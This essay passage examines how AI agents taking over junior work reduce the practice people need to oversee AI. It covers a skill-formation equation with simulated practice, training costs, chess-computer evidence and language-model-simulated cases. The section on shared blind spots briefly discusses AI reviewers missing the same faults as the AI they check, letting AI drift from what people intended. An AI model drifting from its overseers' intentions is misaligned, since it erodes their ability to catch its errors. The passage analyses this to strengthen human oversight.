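An employer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the problem is remote work, the employer can bring juniors and seniors into the same room more often. But if agents have taken the junior tasks, a graduate who sits beside a senior will mostly watch her supervise agents. Hiring figures also don't show which people have a job but learn little from it, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who let the assistant write their code.

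Loss of practice and loss of junior jobs could also reinforce each other. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a firm hires a junior partly for the senior she will become, so anything that slows her learning gives the firm less reason to hire her. They apply this to remote work, but the same logic holds if AI takes away the tasks she would learn from.

### How much simulated practice replaces real work

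Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this loss of training work the "Missing Junior Loop" and propose synthetic practice as the main way to make up for it. In simpler letters than theirs, the equation they use for skill is:

change in S = a × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − fS

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | A person's stock of experience, which she needs in order to check and direct AI |
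| E | Time spent on education, or theory |
| W | Time spent on real routine work |
| P | Time spent on simulated practice |
| σ | How much an hour of simulated practice counts compared with an hour of real work, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | How much theory matters compared with practice, between 0 and 1 |
| a | How quickly study and practice turn into skill |
| f | The share of existing skill that fades in each period |

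Catalini and colleagues call σ fidelity, but it measures what people learn, not how realistic the simulation looks.

Suppose an agent does ten hours of the graduate's work for her. To replace the lost practice, σP must equal 10, so she needs 10 ÷ σ hours of simulation. That is 20 hours if σ is 0.5 and about 11 if σ is 0.9. Whenever σ is below 1, the simulation takes more than the ten hours the agent frees.

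If she spends only those ten hours in the simulator and σ is 0.5, she gets the equivalent of five hours of real practice. If they were her only practice and γ were 0.3, she would gain skill 38% more slowly than with ten hours of real practice (because 0.5^0.7 = 0.62). With σ at 0.9, she would gain it 7% more slowly. Over many years, her skill would level off once new learning only made up for forgetting, and that level would be lower by the same percentages.

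More study is a poor substitute for practice. With γ at 0.3, she would need about five times as much theory to make up for losing half her practice. With no practice, the middle part of the equation is zero however much she reads, and any skill she has fades.

### Who pays for practice that produces nothing

Catalini and colleagues describe the change as a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". Suppose the graduate earns $40 an hour and her routine fixes are worth $30 an hour to the company. The company then loses $100 on every ten hours of real work she does, which is in effect the price of her training.

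Once an agent makes those fixes for almost nothing, the same learning takes 20 paid hours in a simulator if σ is 0.5. The company can't sell anything she does there, so her training now costs $800, or about $444 if σ is 0.9, plus the cost of the simulator. The agent saves the company money, but it would save the same amount whether or not she practised.

An employer may refuse to pay for a graduate's practice, since a rival could hire her once she has learned. Becker expected workers to cover the cost of general training through lower wages, but a graduate who spends her time on exercises does no useful work to offset her wage, so she may have to practise unpaid or buy a course herself. This would favour graduates with savings. Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to synthetic practice, partly because society benefits from having people who can check AI.

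### What the equation takes for granted

The value of σ in the model is assumed rather than measured. It probably varies with the task and falls as simulator hours add up, but the equation uses the same σ for every hour.

The equation also adds simulated practice to real work, which implies that enough of one can replace the other. With σ at 0.5, someone with 80 hours in a simulator and no hours on a live system would learn as much as someone with 40 hours of real work.

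This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Catalini and colleagues' argument. They say that real work exposes people to failures that theory can't predict, but a simulator can show the graduate only failures that follow from its designers' knowledge or its model. They also say that a junior learns which details matter by working beside an expert, but the equation has no term for the expert's presence.

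In another respect, the equation may be too pessimistic about simulation. Simulated faults can follow one another without a wait, so an early hour in a simulator may save more than an hour of live work. The equation doesn't allow for this because σ can't exceed 1, which means an hour in a simulator never teaches more than an hour of work. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create practice far more efficient than ordinary learning on the job, though their equation rules this out.

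An employer with enough trainees could test this by randomly assigning each to 40 hours of real work, 30 hours of real work plus 20 in a simulator, or 80 hours in a simulator. If σ is 0.5 and the equation is right, the three groups should be equally good at tracing real faults without AI. If only the third group does worse, people need at least some real work. If the second group does worse than the first, σ is probably below 0.5, and if it does better, σ is probably above 0.5.

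### Chess players who trained with computers

Chess is an early case of people practising against AI on a large scale. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but hardly reached the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to compare players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000, drawing on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Tournament players compete without a computer's help, so their results measure unaided performance.

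Western and Soviet chess players developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after Soviet players got chess computers too. Access to a chess computer raised a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. Against a previously equal opponent, that raises a player's expected share of the points from 50% to about 51.6%.

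This small effect is an average over everyone who could have bought a chess computer, including those who never did, so regular users probably gained more. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year benefited, and the benefit was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Both results suggest that the computers helped by replacing scarce training partners. A junior engineer whose senior colleagues have no time to train her is in a similar situation.

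But the computers weren't a full replacement, because players with access to them were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because people make careless mistakes that a computer doesn't, so players who practised against a computer saw fewer of them. They suggest that an AI training partner might teach more if it sometimes blundered as a person would.

An engineer who checks AI output needs practice on the mistakes that AI makes. If her exercises contain only the mistakes human programmers make, she may be as badly prepared for an AI agent's errors as those chess players were for human ones.

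Players with computers also entered fewer tournaments, apparently because they needed tournaments less for practice. Similarly, senior staff at a company that buys an AI practice tool may stop running exercises for juniors because the tool seems to provide enough practice. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance* recommends combining AI practice with human partners and real work.

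### Patients and outages played by a language model

A language model could simulate a patient with chest pain, an angry client or a failing payment system. It could respond to whatever the trainee does, produce a new case each time and be available at any hour. Practising against a chess computer can improve a player's unaided performance, but chess is unusually easy to practise this way because the rules are fixed and the computer can't be wrong about who won. A language model that plays a patient may invent symptoms that don't belong together, and if it also grades the trainee, it may praise a bad decision.

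A good trial of such a tool would compare it with the same number of hours of other practice, such as discussing past cases with a senior colleague. Otherwise any benefit might come from spending more time on the subject. The trial would also need to test people without AI, on real cases or with trained actors. In Bastani's experiment with mathematics students, even the safer AI tutor greatly improved scores during practice but not in the exam. A third group could practise with the simulated patient but get no feedback, which would show whether the conversation itself helps or only the feedback does.

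Generated cases may also be too tidy. A simulated patient might describe her symptoms in textbook order, while a real one may forget the important symptom and worry about another. The logs in a generated outage might contain little except clues, without the thousands of irrelevant lines an engineer has to ignore in a real one. A trainee could become very good at these exercises by learning how the model writes. To check for this, the company could mix real and generated incidents and ask experienced engineers to tell them apart. If the engineers can do it easily, they can explain how they recognized the generated incidents, and someone can make those more realistic.

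### Blind spots the trainer shares with the agent

Suppose faults in payment code come in ten equally common kinds, and the team's AI reviewer reliably catches eight of them. A human reviewer is useful mainly for catching the other two. If the same model also writes the graduate's exercises, it may leave those two kinds out because it doesn't detect them, or include them as examples of sound code. She could then get every exercise right and still miss all the faults the AI misses.

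Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checking another AI's work is likely to share its blind spots if the two have the same architecture. The checker then misses plausible mistakes, and the company becomes more confident without becoming safer. In their model, this makes AI drift away from what people intended much faster than it would under human checking, though they assume the size of the effect. They don't discuss using AI to train human checkers, but the danger seems similar, because a person who learned entirely from one model's cases might add little judgement independent of that model's.

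The AI's own past mistakes are again the best starting point. They may be rare, but a model can produce variations on each one by changing the currency, the bank or the order of events. An experienced engineer should decide on the correct answer before the graduate sees the case. Using another supplier's model to write the exercises may also help, if that model doesn't miss the same faults.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

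Some of what a senior engineer knows is tacit knowledge that exists only in her head. She picked it up through practice, from mentors and by handling many real situations. She may know that one bank's system often fails on the first of the month, or that a certain warning has never indicated a real problem. If no record mentions these facts, a model can't put them into an exercise.

The company could ask a senior expert to write down what she knows or record her explanations as she works. That would improve the exercises, but the same records could train an agent to do her job. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Codifier's Curse" for the way experts help to automate their own work by recording how they do it. A senior who expects this may keep the most valuable details to herself. She might share more if the company promised to use her explanations only to train people and she believed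 the promise.

The curse also suggests that synthetic practice may work best for the skills people will soon need least, because an agent may also be able to learn a task that someone can describe well enough to turn into thousands of exercises. This isn't always true. A flight simulator has to show what the aircraft does when the pilot pulls back on the controls, but its designers don't need to know what the best pilot would do. Similarly, a copy of the payment system can show the graduate the results of her repair even if nobody can write down how an expert would have found the fault.

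The company could combine three kinds of practice for the graduate. She could work through past outages and generated variations by hand, fix a few small real bugs each week before an AI reviews her work, and join a senior colleague on live incidents. The senior colleague should say aloud what they are ignoring and why, and when the graduate gets stuck, help her with the next step and then return control. Every three months, the graduate could try to trace real faults that the exercises weren't based on. If several graduates learned just as well without the weekly bugs, the company could give those bugs back to the AI agents.
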